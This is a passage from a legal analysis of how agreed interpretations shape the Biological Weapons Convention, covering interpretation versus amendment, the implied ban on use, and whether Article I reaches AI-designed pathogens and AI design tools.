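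Finally, parties can weaken an interpretation by failing to act on it. The Commission supports this point with *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over factories on a shared river. The International Court of Justice held that an understanding between the two governments did not release Uruguay from its treaty duties, because Uruguay had not carried out the understanding. If BWC parties agreed that Article IV requires controls on certain AI models but almost none adopted any, an interpreter could doubt how seriously they had meant the agreement.

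### A treaty that makes interpretations binding

States can make an agreed interpretation conclusive by providing for it in the treaty, as the United States, Canada and Mexico did in the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which they replaced in 2020. NAFTA allowed foreign investors to bring claims against governments before arbitration tribunals. It also created a Free Trade Commission of ministers from the three countries. Under Article 1131(2), the commission's interpretation of a provision "shall be binding on a Tribunal" hearing an investor's claim.

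NAFTA promised investors "fair and equitable treatment", and some tribunals had read the phrase more generously than the governments wanted. In July 2001, the NAFTA ministers issued notes stating that the phrase required nothing beyond the minimum standard of treatment in customary international law. Article 1131(2) made the notes binding on tribunals, so a tribunal could not reject them in favour of a more generous reading of the treaty's wording. Some investors argued that the notes were really an amendment, which would have required a different procedure.

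The BWC has no similar clause and no tribunal that such interpretations could bind. A government therefore cannot rely on the NAFTA notes to argue that BWC understandings are conclusive. But an understanding can have legal effect without such a clause, as the trade ministers' decision did in the clove cigarettes case.

### When a party changes its mind

The parties can replace an agreed interpretation with a new one. According to paragraph 23 of the commentary to Conclusion 10, the new agreement replaces the old one from the date it comes into existence, "at least with effect for the future". The International Law Commission warns against assuming too readily that this has happened, because states do not usually change their reading of a treaty for short-term reasons.

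A later BWC declaration that merely omitted the 1991 sentence on plants and animals would therefore not change the agreed interpretation. The parties would have to agree on a different one. Because they work by consensus, a government that wanted the change would need every other delegation at the conference to accept it, or at least not block it.

The duty of good faith normally prevents a government from ending an agreed interpretation on its own, but the government could leave the treaty. BWC Article XIII allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the Convention's subject matter have jeopardised its supreme interests. Withdrawal would do it far more political damage than a dispute over one sentence, and it would still have to obey the customary ban on using biological weapons.

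An understanding that rests only on practice is easier to undermine. The Commission draws on the *Peru v. Chile* judgment, in which the Court said that clear disavowals by one party "reduce in a major way the significance of the practice after that date". If governments regulated AI design tools for ten years because they read the BWC as requiring it, and one of them then rejected this reading, an interpreter could still rely on those ten years but would have much less reason to rely on what the others did afterwards. Governments that want a lasting interpretation therefore have good reason to put it in a declaration.

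### Who would apply the interpretation

A government is usually the first to interpret the BWC, when it decides whether its own conduct is lawful. For example, officials may have to decide whether a defensive research programme is consistent with Article I. They must take agreed interpretations into account, but no BWC inspectorate or court checks how they do so. A government can therefore give very little weight to an understanding it finds inconvenient, at least until another party challenges it.

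The challenge would probably begin under Article V, in which the parties undertake to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems. The review conferences of 1986 and 1991 agreed that any party could request a formal consultative meeting, which the article itself does not provide for. The parties have held two such meetings, so at least some understandings have guided what governments do without a court to enforce them.

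Cuba requested the first meeting in 1997. It accused the United States of releasing *Thrips palmi*, a crop-eating insect, from an aircraft over the island. The United States replied that the pilot had only released smoke to signal another aircraft. The British chairman later reported that no definite conclusion had been possible because the case was technically complex and time had passed. The governments mainly disagreed about what had happened, and an agreed interpretation of Article I could not have settled that.

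At the second meeting, in 2022, Russia raised its allegations about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. The parties did not reach consensus on the outcome. Russia then turned to Article VI, which allows a party to complain to the United Nations Security Council if it finds that another party has breached the Convention. Parties must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. Russia proposed a commission of inquiry, but in November 2022 only Russia and China voted for it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten Council members abstained.

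Any of these three opponents could have vetoed the proposal even if it had won the nine votes it needed. A complaint against a permanent member or a state it protects is therefore unlikely to lead to an investigation. Council members may quote BWC understandings in debate, but unlike judges, they need not explain their votes by reference to Article 31. The Council can also impose binding duties under the United Nations Charter regardless of what the BWC means, as it did with Resolution 1540.

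The International Court of Justice would have to give legal reasons for its decision, but a BWC dispute could reach it in only a few ways. The Convention does not give the Court jurisdiction over disputes between the parties. Two governments could agree to submit a dispute, although a government that expected to lose would have little reason to agree. A party could also sue if both sides had made general declarations accepting the Court's jurisdiction and neither declaration excluded the dispute. Fewer than half of the world's states have made such declarations, many with exceptions, and Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that has one.

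An advisory opinion is a more realistic route because it does not depend on any particular government's consent. The United Nations General Assembly can ask the Court for an opinion on any legal question, as it did for the 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons and the 2025 opinion on climate change. It could ask whether Article I covers a certain kind of AI tool and what weight the parties' understandings carry. The World Health Organization would have more difficulty, because the Court refused its request about nuclear weapons in 1996 on the ground that the legality of using them lay outside the organisation's field of activity. An advisory opinion would not be binding in itself, but governments would find it hard to dismiss the Court's reading of the treaty.

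### Treaty-party decisions in American courts

National courts may also have to decide how much legal weight an agreed interpretation carries. The leading American case concerns the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer. Its parties had agreed that developed countries would stop producing and consuming methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005. The Protocol allowed exemptions for uses that the parties agreed were "critical". In March 2004 the parties approved 8,942 metric tons of critical uses for the United States, of which up to 7,659 could come from new production and imports. Users were to draw the rest from existing stocks.

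The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then authorised the full 7,659 tons. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing that the parties' decisions required the EPA to reduce this amount to reflect the country's large stocks, and to reserve those stocks for critical uses. Because the Clean Air Act allowed exemptions only if they were consistent with the Protocol, the group claimed that the EPA had broken American law by departing from the parties' decisions.

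The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the claim. Judge Randolph (2006), in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, wrote for the court that the decisions "are not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act". He gave several reasons:

- **The Constitution.** If the decisions were law, Congress would either have given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed treaty amendments without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. The court preferred a reading that avoided this problem.
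- **The Protocol's text.** Nothing in it suggested that later decisions would bind national courts. Randolph imagined a treaty on saving fuel whose parties later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. Nobody, he wrote, would think that they had changed American law.
- **The content of the decisions.** An interpretation can clarify an ambiguous term, but the Protocol contained no conditions on critical uses to clarify. The parties had filled a gap in the treaty.
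- **The parties' conduct.** When they met again to approve exemptions for 2006, they neither criticised the United States nor used the Protocol's procedure for non-compliance. To the court, this suggested that they saw the decisions as political commitments.

The argument from the parties' conduct is the weakest, because they may have stayed silent for other reasons, such as thinking that the EPA had complied or not wanting a quarrel. The constitutional argument attracted the most attention at the time, as Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) noted. But a later case note, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017), classes it as dicta, remarks that the court did not need for its decision.

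Judge Harry Edwards agreed with the result but stressed that the holding was "precise and limited". His most important point was that the decisions did not interpret anything. He contrasted them with the agreement in *Day v. Trans World Airlines* (1975), in which passengers were injured in a terrorist attack while they waited to board. The court had to decide whether they were already "embarking" under a treaty on airline liability, and it treated a later agreement among airlines as decisive evidence of the treaty parties' shared goals.

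An American judge could use the 1991 statement on plants and animals to help interpret "biological agents", because the statement explains words already in Article I of the BWC. If a declaration listed the security tests that developers of AI design tools must run, a judge would probably treat the list as filling a gap in the treaty, like the conditions on methyl bromide. The BWC's parties would also have less authority to adopt such a list than the Montreal Protocol's parties had to set those conditions, because the Protocol expressly left the exemptions for its parties to decide and the BWC gives its review conferences no such task.

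The ruling does not bind courts outside the federal circuit that decided it, but the Supreme Court took a related position in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). It held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice was not automatically enforceable in American courts, even though the United States had an international duty to comply with it. Likewise, if Article I of the BWC, read with an agreed interpretation, forbids some activity, the United States must refrain from it and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse. But an American company would normally have to comply only with the statutes and regulations the government had adopted.

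## Where interpretation ends and amendment begins

The judges in the methyl bromide case distinguished explaining a treaty from adding to it, and there is a similar distinction in international law. BWC parties may agree at a review conference on any meaning that the Convention's words can support, even one wider than most governments had in mind in 1972. To create a new obligation, they need an amendment, which binds only the parties that accept it. The line is hard to draw because every useful interpretation adds something, even if it only makes the existing meaning more certain.

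### The presumption in favour of interpretation

Under Conclusion 7, an interpreter presumes that parties who reach an agreement about their treaty "intend to interpret the treaty, not to amend or to modify it". The International Law Commission found that states and courts give the parties wide scope to interpret a treaty, and that this scope may go beyond the ordinary meaning of the words.

For example, Article 5 of the 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation does not appear to require a charter flight to obtain permission before landing on the way to its destination. But governments have demanded permission for so long that they now generally accept this requirement as part of the article's meaning. Agreed practice can also reduce a protection. The 1961 treaty on diplomatic relations protects an embassy's cars from "search, requisition, attachment or execution", yet governments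 generally accept that the police may tow one that is illegally parked.

Courts are generous about what counts as interpretation partly because they dislike declaring that states have changed a treaty informally. The International Court of Justice has never expressly held that later practice modified a treaty, although some of its readings are hard to reconcile with the text. The United Nations Charter, for instance, requires "the concurring votes of the permanent members" for most Security Council decisions. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the Court accepted that a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution. Some scholars think this practice had in effect amended the Charter.

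Whether practice can modify a treaty, rather than only help interpret it, is disputed. The Commission's 1966 draft of the Vienna Convention included an article allowing this, but the diplomats in Vienna deleted it by 53 votes to 15, with 26 abstentions. Many writers believe that practice can modify treaties anyway, but the Commission concluded in 2018 that states and courts have not generally recognised this. It noted concerns that informal changes could bypass the amendment procedure the parties had agreed on and cause difficulties under national constitutions, many of which give parliament a say over treaties.

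Courts have taken different positions on how far an agreement between a treaty's parties can change their obligations. In a dispute over bananas, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body held that an agreement on how to apply existing obligations does not include creating new ones. The European Court of Human Rights went much further in a 2010 death penalty case. The text of the European Convention on Human Rights allows the death penalty, but all but two member states had signed a protocol abolishing it in all circumstances, and the member states were consistently observing a moratorium. The court considered this strong evidence that they had amended the Convention.

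The Commission says the difference between interpretation and amendment depends first on the treaty concerned. WTO rules forbid rulings that add to members' obligations. The BWC has no such rule, but its Article XI protects each party from any amendment it has not accepted. If a review conference could amend the BWC through its declaration, parties that did not attend would lose that protection. In theory, all the parties could still amend the BWC through some other form of agreement, since Article 39 of the Vienna Convention does not require an amending agreement to take the same form as the original treaty. But they would have to intend to change their obligations, and a declaration that "reaffirms" what Article I means suggests that they do not.

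### Terms whose meaning changes

An understanding can extend a treaty to something new without amending it if the treaty's terms were open to new meanings from the start. Under Conclusion 8, later agreements and practice may help show whether the parties meant a term's meaning to be "capable of evolving over time".

The best-known recent example concerns the San Juan River in Central America. An 1858 treaty set part of the border along the Costa Rican bank, so the river belonged to Nicaragua, but it gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate there "con objetos de comercio" (for the purposes of commerce). The two countries later disagreed about whether this right covered boats carrying tourists. Nicaragua argued that "commerce" had meant trade in goods in 1858 and that the treaty kept that meaning.

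The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009). It reasoned that states that use a generic term must know that its meaning is likely to change. If they also intend the treaty to last for a very long time or indefinitely, a court should normally presume that they meant the term to take on its new meaning. "Comercio" was generic because it referred to a class of activity, and the treaty had no end date, so the present meaning applied. That meaning included carrying passengers for a real price, whether or not they were tourists.

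Judge Skotnikov disagreed with this reasoning but reached the same result based on the parties' subsequent practice. Costa Rican boats had carried tourists for at least a decade, and Nicaragua had allowed it without protest.

The Court also rejected Costa Rica's broader reading of "commerce". Costa Rica argued that the word included any dealings between people, so that villagers visiting their neighbours and officials providing public services would be navigating for commercial purposes. That reading would have covered virtually every journey on the river and left the words "for the purposes of commerce" with almost no effect.

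The meaning of specific terms is less likely to change. The Commission observes that the Court has mostly kept to the original meaning of expressions such as "main channel" or the "mouth" of a river. In the BWC, "biological agents" and "toxins" are much closer to "commerce", since each names a whole class of things. The Convention also has no end date, as the parties emphasised in 1996, and Article XII requires them to take account of new science. The understandings that Article I covers synthetic, altered and artificially created agents therefore look like ordinary interpretation. Similarly, the 1925 Geneva Protocol bans "bacteriological" methods of warfare, and according to Goldblat's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (1997), states now understand that word to include viruses.

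It is harder to use this reasoning to make a rule stricter. Raxter (2021) argues in *A Dangerous Loophole* that the ordinary meaning of Article I is lenient, so that any peaceful justification, however small, is enough. Raxter then considers how state practice on laboratory safety and security, and an evolving reading of the text, change that meaning.

A justification is normally a reason good enough to support what someone is doing, so a pretext does not qualify. An understanding to that effect would explain the word as it stands, and no one would need to show that its meaning had changed. If the ordinary meaning were lenient enough to admit a pretext, a stricter one would replace the threshold that the parties agreed on in 1972, and that looks more like amendment.

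### Iran's proposal to ban use

The idea that a treaty's terms can change meaning over time does not help with the hardest case under the BWC, the use of biological weapons. Neither the Convention's title nor Article I lists use among the prohibited acts, while the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, lists it in both its title and its first article. None of the five verbs in BWC Article I (develop, produce, stockpile, acquire and retain) has come to mean "use" since 1972, so a ban on use has to follow from the Convention as a whole.

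On the opening day of the 1996 review conference, Iran's delegate asked for a special agenda item on a proposal to add the ban on use to the Convention's title and Article I, according to the BWC Review Conference's *Summary Records of Plenary Meetings* (1996). The president promised consultations, and the Committee of the Whole later took up the proposal.

In the debate that followed, according to the BWC Review Conference's *Chairman's Summary*, every party condemned the use of biological weapons. Many thought Article I already banned it implicitly and that earlier declarations had reflected the same view. They pointed to the ninth paragraph of the preamble, which states the parties' determination "to exclude completely the possibility" of such use. Some also noted that the Security Council and the parties had provided for investigations of alleged use, which would make little sense if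 use were lawful.

Several delegations nevertheless supported an explicit ban and stressed that the Convention provides for amendments. Others had practical objections:

- Once the parties reopened one article, governments could propose changes to others, and the Convention might come out weaker.
- The amendment would bind only the parties that accepted it. The rest would appear to condone the use of biological weapons.
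- National governments would have to ratify the amendment and might need new laws to carry it out.

Supporters replied that such a simple change should not be too difficult, since it would only state what the Convention already implied. This also weakened their case for an amendment, because an interpretation could make the same point explicit without creating two classes of party.

The Fourth Review Conference chose to interpret the Convention rather than amend it. In the final declaration, the parties reaffirmed that any use of biological agents or toxins that is not consistent with peaceful purposes "is effectively a violation of Article I". They said much the same in the Solemn Declaration and under Article IV. Under Article XI, they noted Iran's proposal and encouraged all parties to tell the depositary governments whether the Convention needed an amendment to make the ban on use explicit.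 The conference adopted these texts without objection, although only about 80 of some 140 parties took part. The United Nations press release *Fourth Review Conference on Biological Weapons Convention Concludes* (1996) states that the treaty's language "does not explicitly ban use".

Iran's failed amendment proposal is poor evidence that the Convention lacked a ban on use, because many of the parties that saw no need for an amendment said the Convention already contained one. Goldblat describes Iran's own aim as making the ban "explicit rather than implicit".

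### From possession to use

The main argument for an implied ban on use is that a state can't use a biological weapon without first possessing it. To spray anthrax over a city, a state must make the bacteria or obtain them from someone else, and keep them until the attack. An attack is not a peaceful purpose, so the state would have breached Article I before the attack began.

The argument also works if the state first acquired the agent lawfully. A government might keep a dangerous virus for vaccine research and then decide to attack a neighbour with it. From that point it is retaining at least part of the stock for a hostile purpose, and Article I uses the word "retain".

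But a state could sometimes use a pathogen as a weapon without possessing it, for example by bombing an enemy's vaccine laboratory to release the viruses stored there. The state could hardly deny that this was biological warfare, but it would not have developed, produced, stockpiled, acquired or retained the viruses. The 1996 understanding appears to cover this attack, because it refers to use "in any way and under any circumstances". Here the parties went beyond what the five verbs imply.

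The San Juan judgment helps defend this wider reading. The Court held that villagers on the Costa Rican bank could use the river for essential needs, such as going to school or seeing a doctor, even though these journeys were not commercial and no article expressly allowed them. It inferred the right from the treaty as a whole. It reasoned that the two governments had placed the border on the riverbank knowing that people lived there and travelled by water, and could not have intended to stop those people from living a normal life.

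Similarly, one can argue that states which banned biological weapons to exclude any possibility of their use cannot have meant to leave that use lawful. The comparison has limits, because the Court inferred only a "minimal right" that the villagers needed. A ban on use meets that standard fairly well, since the purpose stated in the preamble would be incomplete without it. The same reasoning would not support a detailed inspection system, even if it would help prevent use.

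The word "effectively" is ambiguous. It may mean that use always breaches Article I, or only that it does so in practice because a state that uses a weapon has normally possessed it first. One delegation had asked for "the most simple and direct wording", but the parties chose something less direct. The two readings give the same result for almost any real attack, but a state that released biological agents by bombing a laboratory could rely on the narrower one, since it never possessed them.

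### Reservations to the Geneva Protocol

The strongest argument against an implied ban comes from the Geneva Protocol's ban on use. Many states joined the Protocol with reservations, which are statements limiting what a state accepts under a treaty. Some reserved the right to use the banned weapons against states outside the Protocol, or in retaliation against a party that used them first.

BWC Article VIII provides that nothing in the Convention limits or detracts from "the obligations assumed by any State" under the Protocol. Goldblat reads this as preserving the reservations, because the reservations define the obligations each state assumed. On that reading, the BWC's drafters left the question of use to the Protocol, and a state with a reservation could still claim a right to retaliate.

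At the 1996 conference, one delegation suggested that drafters might have omitted use from the BWC because of these reservations. It said this raised doubts about whether the Convention banned use at all, and quoted the records of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, where negotiations had begun. Other delegations answered that the Convention complemented the Protocol and did not need to repeat its ban. China had taken a less definite position when it joined the BWC in 1984, calling the absence of an explicit ban a defect that the parties should correct "at an appropriate time".

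Writers who point out the omission may still accept the ban. Goldblat writes that the Convention "does not expressly prohibit" use, but he accepts an implied prohibition "because use presupposes possession". To conclude that there is no ban, a writer would also have to treat the omission as a deliberate choice to leave use outside the Convention.

That stricter view is difficult to maintain. Article VIII says that the BWC does not weaken the Protocol, but it does not prevent the BWC from adding to the Protocol. A state that reserved a right to retaliate also promised in BWC Article I never "in any circumstances" to have the weapons it would need. The negotiating records are only supplementary evidence and cannot easily displace an agreement between the parties.

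The parties' later conduct has also weakened the argument from reservations. In 1996 they declared that a right to retaliate was "totally incompatible" with the ban on developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring and retaining biological weapons, and called on states that still had such reservations to withdraw them. Ireland withdrew its reservation in 1972, Britain in 1991 and France in 1996. Most parties to the Protocol have now withdrawn their reservations to avoid contradicting the disarmament treaties, according to The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026).

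Goldblat takes these withdrawals as recognition that the BWC bans use by implication. They are good evidence of this, though a government might also withdraw a reservation because it had no weapons to retaliate with or wanted to encourage others to do the same. Together with the 1996 declaration, they make the implied ban the better reading of the Convention.

### Recipients below the level of the state

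The 1991 understanding that Article III covers recipients at every level, including subnational ones, raises a different problem because the article contains a list. The parties repeated the understanding in 1996, and a BWC Review Conference committee paper from 2011 contains nearly the same sentence. A reader could easily take the understanding to cover everything Article III forbids, including any help a government gives to terrorists.

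The ban on transfers covers "any recipient whatsoever", but the ban on assistance covers only states, groups of states and international organisations. A government that gives a terrorist group a vial of anthrax breaches the ban on transfers. If it only teaches the group how to grow anthrax from a soil sample, it has not transferred an agent, and the ban on assistance does not cover help to such a group.

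Goldblat says that "any recipient whatsoever" in the ban on transfers includes subnational groups and individuals, and then describes the ban on assistance separately. This application of the understanding fits the text of Article III, which uses "recipient" only for transfers.

The United Nations final document of 1996 is further evidence. Just before affirming that Article III covers subnational recipients, the parties welcomed statements by new members that they had neither transferred weapons to any recipient nor assisted any state, group of states or international organisation in acquiring them. They thus repeated the separate lists for transfer and assistance. Two paragraphs later, they said that states should consider how to prevent individuals and subnational groups from acquiring agents "through transfers".

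A wider reading would have to add terrorist groups and private persons to the list in the ban on assistance. Its supporters could point to the Convention's purpose, since a weapon is no less dangerous in private hands. But if the list covered everyone, it would have no effect, just as Costa Rica's reading would have left the phrase "for the purposes of commerce" without effect.

The parties have more freedom with the words "not in any way to assist". Sims argued in 2001 that this phrase covers a state's reckless help, because Article III does not say that the help must be deliberate. An understanding that adopted this reading would make the duty stricter, but it would still be interpretation, because the words are general enough to have that meaning. Adding a new kind of recipient to the list would probably require an amendment.

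### A test for new understandings

These cases suggest four questions to ask about any new understanding:

1. Which words of the Convention does it explain? If it explains none, it must follow from the Convention as a whole, as the ban on use does.
2. Can those words bear the proposed meaning today? A general term can cover new things, but a closed list cannot gain new members.
3. Would the rest of the article still have some effect?
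4. Would a party have to do something that the Convention had left it free not to do, such as admit inspectors or file a report?

The fourth question needs care because a party may have overlooked a duty it had all along. The table applies the test to several understandings, two of them hypothetical.

| Understanding | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Article I covers artificially created agents | Interpretation | "Agents" is a general term |
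| Use is effectively a violation of Article I | Interpretation | It follows from the ban on possession and the purpose in the preamble |
| Article III bans transfers to terrorist groups | Interpretation | The text says "any recipient whatsoever" |
| Article III bans assistance to terrorist groups (hypothetical) | Probably amendment | The text lists whom a party may not assist |
| Every party must admit international inspectors (hypothetical) | Amendment | No article contains such a duty |

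In doubtful cases, the presumption in Conclusion 7 favours interpretation, particularly if the parties say they are explaining a named article and none of them objects. The charter flight example shows that parties can go quite far by interpretation. The presumption is much weaker if delegations say during the debate that they are creating a new duty, or if they set a starting date for it, which a clarification of existing law would not normally need.

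An understanding that fails the test can still be a political commitment, like the annual confidence-building reports. The parties can sometimes reach the same result through a different article. For example, they cannot easily read terrorist groups into the list in Article III, but Article IV already requires each government to prevent anyone on its territory from making or acquiring biological weapons.

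## Whether Article I covers AI design tools

Whether an understanding on AI would interpret the Convention or amend it depends on how far Article I already reaches. Someone who says that the article "covers" AI design tools could be making any of four claims:

- Article I covers a pathogen or toxin that someone designed with AI.
- Designing such an agent on a computer already counts as "developing" it.
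- The tool itself is one of the items that Article I bans.
- A state breaches Article I merely by possessing the tool.

A government could accept the claim about agents and reject the other three. The claims about the tool and its possession are nearly equivalent, because Article I forbids a state to "acquire or retain" only the items it bans.

### Agents that someone designed with AI

Article I classifies an agent by its type, its quantity and the justification for having it, regardless of how it was designed. If a model proposes the genome of a virus and a laboratory assembles it, the result is a microbial agent like any other. The words "whatever their origin or method of production" make it hard to argue otherwise.

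Alexanian and colleagues rely on the same words in their analysis of synthetic DNA. Their reasoning also applies to AI design tools, as does their point that the meaning of a term as general as "biological agents" should evolve with technology.

It is grammatically unclear whether the words on origin apply to agents or only to toxins. The French text, which Article XV makes equally authentic, does not settle this, because the phrase also comes directly after "toxines" in the Swiss government's official edition, *Convention sur l’interdiction de la mise au point, de la fabrication* (1972). The 1986 understanding on "artificially created" agents is therefore the better authority for agents designed by a model.

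The harder cases concern what counts as an agent or toxin. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* describes a March 2025 report by the American National Academies that examined the design of biomolecules, including toxins, separately from the modification of known pathogens. The parties agreed in 1991 that the Convention covers altered agents, which includes modified pathogens, but its coverage of newly designed poisons is less clear. In 1986 the parties described toxins as being "of a microbial, animal or vegetable nature" and added their synthetic analogues. A model can be used to design a poisonous protein unlike any found in an organism, and a state might argue that such a protein is not an analogue of any natural toxin.

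That argument is weak for a protein that harms the body the way a natural toxin does, especially if living cells produce it. It is stronger for a small synthetic molecule, which most people would call a chemical. The Chemical Weapons Convention would usually cover both, because it defines a toxic chemical by its harmful action on life processes, regardless of origin.

The Netherlands raised a similar problem before the 2006 review conference. According to the University of Bradford's *Development of the BTWC* (2024), a lecture on the Convention's history, the Dutch government imagined microscopic machines built from DNA and protein that would imitate an enzyme or toxin. It worried that "this degree of artificiality might exclude the technology from the Convention", and recommended treating its misuse as a violation of Article I. The 2006 declaration does not name nanotechnology, but its general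 sentence on all scientific and technological developments supports the Dutch position.

Disagreement about what counts as a "biological agent" predates AI. *The INTENT Framework*, by Bijl, Cürük and Ding, recounts that after Cuba accused the United States of releasing a crop-eating insect, Denmark and the Netherlands said that the Convention does not cover insects. Whether or not a state shares this view, its answer would be the same for an insect engineered with the help of an AI model.

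### Whether computer design is "development"

Suppose a state's scientists use a model to design a more contagious influenza virus as a weapon, then store the sequence and never make the virus. Because no agent exists, the state has breached Article I only if designing the virus counts as "developing" an agent.

The structure of the article suggests that they were. A state can produce, stockpile, acquire or retain only something that exists, so if "develop" also required a physical agent, it would add little to "produce". In ordinary speech, engineers develop an aircraft for years before one is built, and much of that work is design. The preamble's aim of excluding any possibility of biological weapons also supports this reading.

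A state could reply that Article I bans developing agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, and that a sequence file has no quantity. Article II also requires parties to destroy or divert the agents they possess, which plainly refers to physical material. These points show that the file is not an agent, but the state could still have been developing one, because people develop things they do not yet have. The reference to quantity does not help the state much either. If a type of virus has no peaceful use, any amount the state plans to make is unjustified.

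The French text uses "mettre au point" for "develop", which means bringing something into working order. The phrase can describe a long process of refinement, but it also implies work towards something that functions. A list of a thousand untested sequences might therefore be too early a step to count as development, even if the people who generated it intended to make a weapon.

The drafting history gives a state its best argument that Article I does not cover AI design tools. Article I does not mention research, but the British draft conventions of 1969 and 1970 would have banned "research aimed at production of the kind prohibited", according to a passage from Sims's *The Evolution of Biological Disarmament* that the Bradford lecture quotes. A state could argue that designing sequences on a computer is research, and that the negotiators left weapons research out of Article I after seeing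 drafts that banned it.

Sims evidently thought the omission mattered, because he suggested that the Fifth Review Conference might either return to the British language or declare that research and development are so closely related that the same condition must constrain both. The conference broke down without doing either.

The omission is weak evidence, however. Drafting records are a supplementary means of interpretation under Article 32, and the omission has more than one possible explanation. The negotiators may have wanted to leave research unrestricted, or they may have thought that "develop" already covered any research that had turned into weapons work, or that governments could not police a ban on research. American policy at the time did not distinguish research from development. In February 1970, as Goldblat notes, the United States said that it would confine its military programmes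 on agents and toxins to "research and development for defensive purposes". Under that policy, a defensive purpose could justify either activity.

Sims conceded that it was unclear when a line of research would cross the threshold, but he thought a declaration would at least shift the burden of proof to the researcher. AI makes the threshold harder to find. When a weapons programme needed one group to study a virus and another to turn it into a weapon, an outsider could look for the handover between them. With a design model, one person can go from a general question about viruses to a specific candidate in a single session.

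The designers' request to the model is therefore a better guide to whether they are developing an agent than the stage they have reached. A scientist who surveys which mutations help a virus to spread is doing research, even if the results could help a weapons programme. A team that sets a military specification, ranks the model's candidates against it and picks one to make is developing an agent. On the better reading of Article I, that team is in breach before it makes anything physical. But this reading is an inference from one verb, "develop", and a government could cite the British drafts against it.

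### Whether a model is "equipment"

The second paragraph of Article I bans weapons, "equipment" and means of delivery if they are "designed to use such agents or toxins" in war or for another hostile purpose. A protein design model is not a means of delivery, so the argument that this paragraph bans it depends on the word "equipment".

Equipment ordinarily means physical apparatus. Article X supports that meaning because it promises exchanges of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information, which suggests that the drafters distinguished information from equipment. But the word is general, and the meaning of a general word can expand. The International Court of Justice accepted that "commerce" on the San Juan River had expanded from goods to include tourism, and "equipment" could similarly expand to include the software that modern machines need to run. A state that disagreed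 would have to explain why a sprayer's control program was not part of the sprayer.

The words "designed to use such agents" are a more serious obstacle. A sprayer or a bomb uses an agent by spreading it, whereas a design model generates a design for an agent that someone must make before anybody can use it. Treating the model as equipment designed to *use* agents would require reading "use" broadly enough to include the steps that lead up to an attack.

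Article IX makes it difficult to read the second paragraph of Article I as covering design tools. There, the parties promised to negotiate about chemical weapons, including equipment specially intended for the "production or use" of chemical agents. The drafters mentioned production in Article IX but left it out of the second paragraph of Article I. Even a fermenter built to grow anthrax is therefore not clearly banned under that paragraph, although a state that grew anthrax in it for an attack would breach the ban on producing agents. A design model is used at an earlier stage than a fermenter, so the wording is even less likely to cover it.

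The French text could support a wider reading. It requires the equipment to be "destinés à l'emploi" of agents, which is closer to "intended for" than to "designed to". Intention can change after an object leaves the factory, so on this reading an ordinary crop-duster might be banned once an army set it aside for spreading plague. Under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention, the authentic texts are presumed to mean the same thing, and an interpreter who cannot otherwise reconcile them looks to the treaty's purpose. The French wording might therefore bring in more dual-use machinery, but it does little to bring in design models, because "emploi" also means use and the equipment must still be intended for using agents.

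Some AI software for delivering agents, rather than designing them, could meet the test. If an army trained a model to steer drones so that they spread a pathogen over a city, or built a program into a warhead to time the pathogen's release, the software would be part of a system designed to use an agent.

If a design model is not a banned item, a state does not breach Article I by acquiring or keeping it. The model may still be evidence. Investigators who found it beside a military specification, a list of candidate viruses and an order for DNA would have good reason to conclude that the state was developing an agent.

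### Switzerland's reservation and the American reply

Switzerland complained that the equipment clause was vague before the Convention opened for signature. In a note of 7 April 1972, its ambassador told Washington that the clause would be hard to apply because hardly any equipment was specific to biological warfare. When Switzerland ratified on 4 May 1976, it formally reserved the right "to decide for itself what auxiliary means fall within that definition".

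The American government's 2013 list of parties reproduces both the reservation and the American reply of 18 August 1976. The United States thought that the clause applied only to items whose design indicated either that they "could have no other use than that specified" or that they were "specifically intended to be capable of the use specified". It agreed with Switzerland that few such items existed, but did not accept that this alone entitled a state to decide for itself which items the clause covered. It objected to the reservation but acknowledged that the Convention was in force between the two countries.

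A general protein model falls outside both parts of the American test, since it has many other uses and its developers did not build it for war. A model that an army trained to design weapons comes closer to meeting the test, because its training could show a specific hostile intention. Even then, the test applies to the intended use of an agent, not to designing one.

The American reading is the view of one party, so it counts only as supplementary practice. The United States sent its note to the other states that had signed or joined at Washington, but their silence is weak evidence that they accepted the reading. The note was mainly about whether Switzerland could make the reservation, and a government could agree with the objection without having studied the test.

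The 11 April 2024 version of the official Swiss edition of the Convention still includes the reservation, and Switzerland does not appear to have withdrawn it since. If a review conference declared that some AI models are "equipment", Switzerland could join the consensus and still claim the right to decide for itself what the clause means. Other parties could answer that it had already exercised that right by joining the consensus.

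The practical risk seems small. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Biological weapons* describes the clause as a ban on equipment and means of delivery "intended to deploy such weapons". This conventional reading would leave out design software.

The reservation matters more as a record that governments saw the problem from the start. Sims mentioned a proposal by researchers at Bradford that the Fifth Review Conference should record an understanding of "weapons, equipment or means of delivery", and perhaps of "hostile purposes". The conference would have been the natural occasion to say whether the clause extends to software, but it produced no declaration.

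### What the existing sentence already does

Under the sentence that the parties adopted in 2006, Article I applies to every relevant scientific development, whether or not it comes from the life sciences. It would be hard for a state to exclude models trained on biological data by arguing that machine learning belongs to computer science and is not "relevant to the Convention", because at least one depositary government had already presented computing to the parties as relevant. Britain submitted a 29-page review of science to them in 2001, five years before they adopted the sentence, and the Bradford lecture lists bioinformatics among the review's 23 topics.

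The sentence therefore rules out any claim that AI is too new, or too far from biology, to fall under Article I. It also supports the interpretation that a state using AI to design a weapon is developing that weapon, just as it would be if it grew the weapon in flasks.

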